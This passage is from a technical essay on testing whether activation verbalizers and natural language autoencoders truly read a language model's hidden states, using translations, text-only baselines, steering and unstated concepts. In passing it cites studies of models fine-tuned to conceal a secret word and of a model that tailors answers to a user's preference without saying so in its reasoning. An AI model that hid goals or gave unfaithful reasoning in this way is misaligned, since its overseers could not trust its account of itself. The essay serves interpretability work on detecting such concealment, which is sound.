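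None of the 14 categories of analogy pairs a word with its translation, so using the method on translation sets is also a proposal. One version would subtract the French "citron" from "nuage" and add the English "lemon". Under the additive model,

$$(z_{CLOUD} + z_{French}) - (z_{LEMON} + z_{French}) + (z_{LEMON} + z_{English}) = z_{CLOUD} + z_{English}$$

The description should mention clouds but not French. If an NLA can decode "nuage" and "cloud" separately but not this combination, the concept and language may be less separable than the additive model assumes.

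The simpler version subtracts one translation from the other:

$$h_{pilv} - h_{cloud} = (z_{C,pilv} - z_{C,cloud}) + (z_{Estonian} - z_{English})$$

If the two words have exactly the same meaning for the model, the first bracket is zero and only the difference in language remains. A good description would then mention Estonian but not weather or medicine. For "рука" minus "hand", it might mention arms as well as Russian.

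However, the NLA rescales every vector to the same length before reading it. A tiny, accidental difference between two states therefore reaches the NLA at the same strength as a large one, and the NLA will describe it anyway. Blasi Núñez and colleagues use a measure called activation shift that can help. It is 0 when two states are the same and 1 when they differ about as much as the model's states typically vary across unrelated neutral prompts. For models fine-tuned to hide a secret word, the median shift from the original model on neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.18. Researchers should measure the shift between translations first and be wary of descriptions of very small differences.

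The part of the difference due to language could also hide a difference in meaning. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues examined models fine-tuned to give bad advice, the descriptions usually opened with the format of the text, such as a blog article, and mentioned the subject of the advice only in passing. Descriptions of Estonian–English differences might likewise be mostly about Estonian. To reduce this effect, the researcher could average the difference over many translation pairs and subtract that average from each pair's difference. The remainder should be closer to that pair's difference in meaning.

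NLAs also tend to use certain words even where they don't apply. In one experiment, researchers used NLAs to describe how each of 20 models with a secret word differed from the original model. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models, but "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" also appeared often for models with other secret words. If descriptions of the difference between "pilv" and "cloud" mention medicine, anyone running the translation test should check whether medicine also appears for unrelated pairs.

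Extra training on differences raised the share of descriptions containing the right secret word from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B. Both models were left out of the training. With rates this low, a description that mentions no difference in meaning is poor evidence that the model represents two translations as having the same meaning. A specific difference, such as a mention of arms for "рука", is more useful because a bilingual speaker can check it.

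## What agreement across languages does not prove

Even if a verbalizer names CLOUD for "cloud", "nuage" and "Wolke", changes its answer for "lemon", and is equally accurate in every language, it may reveal only which word the subject model received. The hidden state at "nuage" may preserve the word itself. A verbalizer that can recover the word and translate French can then answer "cloud", whether or not the subject model connected the two words.

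A verbalizer can take a shortcut that researchers call text inversion, in which it reconstructs the nearby input text and answers from that. Translation tests are especially vulnerable to it because most verbalizers are multilingual language models. Changing the language is meant to stop a verbalizer from relying on spelling, but this works only if the verbalizer can't translate.

### Benchmarks that need no hidden states

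In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a popular set of verbalizer benchmarks requires privileged information, which they define as information someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. Each question asks for a fact about something named in the input, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The researchers compared two verbalizers with a text-only baseline, the same language model given the original text and the question but no hidden states. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of question.

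| Model | LatentQA | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Neither verbalizer beat the baseline on average, even though the scoring put the baseline at a disadvantage. An answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens, and models that answer from text tend to be wordier.

These scores show that the questions can be answered without hidden states, but not that LatentQA answered them by recovering the text. With Llama, LatentQA did better than the baseline on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) but worse on the countries that dishes come from (0.45 against 0.58), so the two methods may work differently.

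Li and colleagues then tested whether the hidden states contain enough of the text for the shortcut to work. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from layer-15 states, and gave an ordinary Llama only the reconstructed text. When the reconstruction used the states at every token, Llama again averaged 0.64. With the state at only one token, the best combination averaged about 0.31. Patchscopes averaged about 0.10 under comparable conditions, with one source layer and one target layer.

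A single state evidently preserves much less of the text than a full set does. But in a translation test on single nouns, the verbalizer only has to recover one word, from the position where that word has just ended.

### Answers from the verbalizer's own knowledge

A verbalizer can also add facts that aren't stored in the subject model. To detect this, Li and colleagues invented people, gave each one a home country and five favourite things, such as a food and a sport, and fine-tuned a subject model on their biographies. The verbalizers were not trained on the biographies, so they could get the facts right only by decoding them from the subject model's hidden states or by chance.

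The researchers made three versions of the data. In the first, the facts fit the stereotypes for each name. In the second, they shuffled the facts among the people. In the third, they invented fantasy people and facts. The table gives the accuracy for home country, with Llama as the subject model.

| Facts about each person | Text only | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the name | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
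| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LatentQA apparently scored 0.72 by recovering the name and guessing the facts from it. When it read states from the model trained on shuffled facts, which no longer matched the names, its answers fit the original stereotyped facts better than the ones the subject model had learned.

The zeros in the last row probably exaggerate the failure. In a larger version of the fantasy data, a linear probe identified the facts only 18% to 38% of the time, depending on the kind of fact, so the states may have contained little for a verbalizer to find.

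Li and colleagues also reversed the arrangement, teaching the fantasy facts to the verbalizer but not to the subject model. LatentQA still gave the "right" answer between 12% and 45% of the time. Guessing from a memorised list could explain the lower scores, because each kind of fact had at most ten possible values, but the answers came from the verbalizer whether or not it was guessing.

A translation test would not detect this problem. If a verbalizer recovers an Italian-sounding name and guesses "Italy", it will probably make the same guess when the surrounding sentence is in French or German, because its associations stay the same when the subject model's input changes language.

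### Tasks that the nearby text can't solve

A better test of an activation oracle uses questions that the nearby text doesn't answer. One set of such tests on Qwen3-32B gave discouraging results on three tasks.

- **Hidden influence.** The model changed its answer to suit the user's stated preference, but its reasoning never mentioned the preference. Given the states for the whole reply, the oracle separated these replies from uninfluenced ones with an AUC of only 0.60, where 0.5 is chance.
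- **Arithmetic.** The oracle had to predict the model's answer before the model wrote it. It kept returning "10" and "12", even when the correct answer was −8369.
- **Missing information.** The model received either a complete problem or one that lacked a necessary measurement. The oracle then read states from phrases that appeared in both kinds of reply, such as "No, because it's a". It gave the same classification for both in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing.

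The last task changes the model's situation but keeps the text the same, which is almost the reverse of a translation test. A verbalizer that only recovers text would fail this task but would pass a translation test, because the translated text still expresses the same concept. The result isn't conclusive, though, because the states at such neutral phrases may contain little about the missing measurement, which a probe could have checked.

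Bauer and colleagues responded to these tests with better training and evaluation. They attribute the poor result on hidden influence largely to the oracles' bias toward "No". That can't be the whole explanation, because the 0.60 was already an AUC. Their own AUC was higher, but it came from a different task.

Their changes to training are a stronger reply. They had another language model split the subject model's reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle received hidden states from the first part only, so recovering that text would not help it much. Training on these questions raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and all their changes together raised it to 0.435.

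Bauer and colleagues also asked why Qwen3-8B was about to revise its reasoning. The original oracle, reading the last 50 states, outscored Qwen3-8B itself, which had the full text. So oracles don't always depend on text inversion. But Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings a person could learn as much by reading the model's written reasoning.

### Finding a state is not explaining it

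A related objection to NLAs would apply even if they never recovered the input text. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can identify a hidden state without correctly describing what the state does.

A description might contain two claims. The first is that the state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor. If so, deleting the second would not affect the reconstruction, and a false claim about the state's purpose could score as well as a true one, as long as its wording led to a similar vector.

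Denamganaï found that the reconstructor was more sensitive to light rewording than to a single false claim. In one example, a description of a conversation correctly mentioned trademark compliance, and a rival version changed "trademark" to "copyright". On average, single false claims like this increased the reconstruction error, measured as an angle between vectors, by 0.06 degrees. Light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees.

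Chalnev's decoder shows the same gap. Its descriptions nearly always picked out the right activation, but according to Denamganaï, linear probes classified the same activations better than the decoder did. Denamganaï also cites an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B in which researchers started an NLA's training from deliberately false descriptions. This NLA explained almost as much of the variance as a normal one (0.68 against 0.70), but an automatic judge rated only 0.7% of its claims plausible. The figure for the normal NLA was also low, at 7.6%.

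Šekrst and Geld accept that the developers of NLAs don't treat reconstruction as proof and supported their main findings with other methods. They worry about cases like hidden objectives, where no other method may be available.

Agreement between languages on a concept doesn't show that the rest of a description is true. Suppose an NLA describes both "cloud" and "nuage" as "clouds, as the model prepares to discuss the weather". The shared word "clouds" is some evidence about the concept. But the verbalizer could habitually add claims about what the model is preparing to do, in which case the claim would appear in both descriptions whether or not it was true. Researchers should score such claims separately and not treat agreement on the concept as evidence for them.

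### One text, three secret words

The best evidence against text inversion as a complete explanation comes from keeping the text fixed and changing the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* does this with the models that conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow". There are three such versions of each of four base models. The NLAs were trained only on the base models, so they could not have learned the concealed words in training.

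All three versions received the same prompts, none of which contained a secret word. One prompt was "Answer with a single word only. What is the secret word in this text?" At the same token of this prompt, the NLA for Gemma-3-12B described moon trivia for one version, word associations for "ship" for another, and snow and ice vocabulary for the third.

Across positions where the text was identical, the NLAs named the model's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time, depending on the base model, and one of the other two secret words at most 2.8% of the time. Text inversion can't explain this difference, because the text was the same for all three versions of the model. The verbalizer's own knowledge can't explain it either, because the same NLA decoded all three.

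This is strong evidence that the descriptions depend on the hidden state, but the secret words are a favourable case because fine-tuning had trained each model to organise whole conversations around one word. A concept that a model works out briefly while answering an ordinary question may be represented much more weakly.

The same models could support a translation test that text inversion can't pass. A researcher could ask all three for the secret word in English, French and German. The NLA should mention the moon for the "moon" model in every language, and should mention a ship or snow when the other two receive the same French sentence. $A_{same}$ would compare one model across languages, and $A_{lang}$ would compare different models on the same text. A verbalizer that relied on the text would get an $A_{lang}$ close to its repeat agreement, because the text would be the same for all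 three models.

The researcher would first have to check that each model still holds its secret in French and German, since its fine-tuning may have been entirely in English.

### Adding a text-only reader

The simplest control for an ordinary translation set is a text-only reader, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues. The researcher gives a language model the input up to the token whose activation the verbalizer reads, asks the same question, and scores the answers the same way. If possible, the reader should be the model the verbalizer is based on, so that both have the same knowledge of French.

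On single nouns, even a perfect verbalizer could only match this control, because a good multilingual model given "nuage" will nearly always answer "cloud". A test on common nouns therefore can't show that the verbalizer found anything beyond the input, but it can still show that the state preserves enough to identify the word's meaning.

The text-only control is more informative when the reader does badly. Suppose the reader answers 30% of a set of questions correctly and an oracle answers 55%, with similar figures in French and German. The oracle must be getting some information from the states that the reader couldn't get from the text. A stronger reader might close the gap, so the comparison holds only for the reader tested.

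The reader should also receive the whole passage. An oracle that reads the state at the last token may have access to information from all of it, because the subject model has already processed the earlier text. Comparing the oracle with a reader given only the last few words would make the oracle look better than it is. Denamganaï recommends a text-only control for NLAs but has not yet run one.

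### Changing the state and keeping the text

The researcher can also change the hidden state directly, for example by using a steering vector to push the model toward a particular personality without changing the conversation. Denamganaï points out that a text-only reader must then perform at chance, because it sees the same transcript in both conditions.

The researcher needs independent evidence that the vector changed the model, such as a difference in how the model continues the conversation. They also need to check that the altered states are similar enough to those the verbalizer was trained on, or the verbalizer may fail for that reason alone.

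Some evidence suggests that oracles can pass such a test. In the experiments that produced the poor results on Qwen3-32B, researchers also steered the model toward a pirate persona. When the steering was weak, another language model detected nothing unusual in the text, but the oracle detected the shift.

For a translation set, a researcher might replace CLOUD with LEMON in the state at "nuage" and check whether the description changes to lemons. If it does, the description depends on the state. But the altered state may resemble that of a model that has just read "citron", and a verbalizer that recovers words and translates them would also output "lemon". For single words, this control can't distinguish a concept from a recovered word, because the two always occur together. The researcher needs inputs that convey the concept without containing a word for it.

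### A concept that no prompt contains

Two-step questions can lead a model to use a concept that the prompt never mentions. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An internal feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and activated one for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento", so it had evidently used the concept of Texas to reach its original answer.

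A multilingual version could use the following prompts, whose unstated concept is ITALY.

| Language | Prompt | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| English | The capital of the country shaped like a boot is | Rome |
| French | La capitale du pays en forme de botte est | Rome |
| German | Die Hauptstadt des Landes, das wie ein Stiefel aussieht, ist | Rom |

A landmark would be a worse clue than a boot because names such as "Machu Picchu" have the same spelling in many languages, and translation can give the answer away. For example, the usual German name for the Great Wall, "Chinesische Mauer", includes the word for "Chinese".

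The researcher first checks that the subject model completes all three prompts correctly, then reads the state at the last token of the clue ("boot", "botte" and "aussieht") at several layers. A description counts as a success only if it mentions Italy. "A country shaped like a boot" doesn't count, even if it appears in all three languages, because it only repeats the prompt.

"Rome" doesn't count either, because it is the answer, not the intermediate step. A second question with the same clue helps separate the two. If the prompt asks for the largest island of the country shaped like a boot, the answer changes to Sicily, but the description at "boot" should still mention Italy. The contrast input keeps the question and changes the clue: "The capital of the country with a maple leaf on its flag is". The description should then mention Canada.

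A verbalizer could pass all the tests so far by recovering the clue from the activation and solving it itself. A reader given only the prompt text would also say "Italy". The prompt still contains the information needed to work out the concept even when it doesn't name it, so the researcher also has to change the activation.

A researcher could swap the Jacobian lens's directions for "Italy" and "Canada" while leaving the boot clue in the prompt. If the subject model then answers "Ottawa", the swap has changed a representation that the model uses to reach its answer. The researcher then gives the altered state to the verbalizer. An output of "Canada" would mean that the verbalizer is following the subject model's state, while "Italy" would suggest that it is solving the clue itself. If the subject model still answers "Rome", the swap has failed and the verbalizer's description is weak evidence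 either way.

Some exchanges will fail, as they did in Sonnet 4.5, so the researcher should use many questions and report how many exchanges work in each language.

### When the subject model gets one language wrong

The subject model's mistakes can also help detect a verbalizer that answers from its own knowledge. Suppose the model answers the boot question with "Rome" in English but with the Thai word for "Athens" in Thai. It may have represented the country as Greece in the Thai version. If so, a good verbalizer should mention Italy for the English state and Greece for the Thai one. A verbalizer that mentions Italy both times would score higher on agreement but describe the subject model less accurately.

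Suppose the subject model answers 100 two-step questions correctly in English, but in Thai it names the capital of the wrong country on 20 of them. If the verbalizer names that wrong country for 15 of the 20, it is probably decoding what the subject model represented. If it names the correct country for 15 of them, it is more likely recovering the Thai text and answering the question itself.

The second result could also occur if the model represented Italy correctly and went wrong only when it looked up or wrote the capital. A linear probe for the country, or a patch into another prompt about that country, could test whether the model represented Italy correctly.

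This control works best when the subject model and the verbalizer have learned different facts. A verbalizer based on the subject model may make the same mistake when it reads the Thai text, so its answer would match the subject model's for the wrong reason. Testing a text-only reader in Thai would reveal this. A researcher can also create the differences by fine-tuning the subject model on invented facts, as Li and colleagues did. The researcher would then need to check with a probe that the states contain those facts, and test whether the subject model can use them in each language.

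### The same wrong answer in every language

Agreement can also result from a verbalizer making the same error in every language. Suppose it detects that a state concerns a fruit but tends to name a common one. It returns "apple" for the English "quince", the French "coing" and the German "Quitte", so the three readings agree but are all wrong. Comparing them with the reading for "lemon" won't reveal the error if the verbalizer decodes "lemon" correctly.

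The corrected agreement score can miss such errors entirely. Take 100 concepts, of which 50 belong to ten groups of five, such as five fruits or five birds. Assume that the verbalizer describes every member of a group as its most common member, in every language and on every reading, and gets the other 50 concepts right. It is correct for 60 concepts and wrong for 40. Translations and repeated readings always match, so $A_{same}$ and $A_{rep}$ are both 1. Each group contains 20 ordered pairs of different concepts that wrongly match, so

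$$A_{diff} = \frac{10 \times 20}{100 \times 99} \approx 0.02$$

and the corrected score is

$$\frac{1 - 0.02}{1 - 0.02} = 1$$

The verbalizer gets a perfect score while misidentifying 40% of the concepts. The chance correction does little because most pairs of concepts come from different groups. If the researcher compares only concepts within a group, every pair matches and the problem is obvious. Checking the verbalizer's answers against the known concepts would also reveal it.

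There is indirect evidence that verbalizers make errors of this kind. The oracle that returned "10" and "12" for every arithmetic problem would probably have done the same for problems in French. LatentQA's tendency to report facts that fit a person's name is another example, because the stereotype comes from the verbalizer, not the input language.

A verbalizer trained mostly on English text might also be biased towards concepts typical of English-speaking countries. Suppose a researcher asks the subject model, in English and in Polish, what people usually eat at Christmas. The model might represent turkey for the English prompt and carp, a traditional dish in Poland, for the Polish one. A biased verbalizer could report turkey for both. If the researcher expected translations to match, they would count this as a success, even though the report for the Polish prompt is wrong.

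Running the verbalizer with no hidden state, or on hidden states from unrelated text, can reveal such a bias. The concepts that appear most often in these runs deserve extra suspicion in the translation test. The translation set should also include rare concepts alongside common ones from the same group, and some prompts whose correct answer differs between cultures.

### Which claim each control supports

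| Control | Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Translations and contrast inputs alone | Descriptions follow the meaning in every language | The state preserves enough of the input to identify its meaning, possibly just the word |
| Text-only reader | The verbalizer answers questions that the reader can't | The state contains information that this reader couldn't get from the text |
| Same text, changed state | Descriptions change with the state | The verbalizer uses the state and doesn't rely only on the original text |
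| Unstated concept | Descriptions name the concept in every language | Either the subject model or the verbalizer worked out the concept |
| Unstated concept with an exchange | The subject model's answer and the description both change | The subject model used the concept in that language, and the verbalizer can read it |
| Questions that the subject model gets wrong in one language | Descriptions match the mistake, but a text-only reader's answers don't | The verbalizer reports what the subject model represented and not what it knows itself |
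| Close contrasts, rare concepts and known answers | Descriptions stay distinct and correct | The agreement doesn't come from a shared bias toward common concepts |
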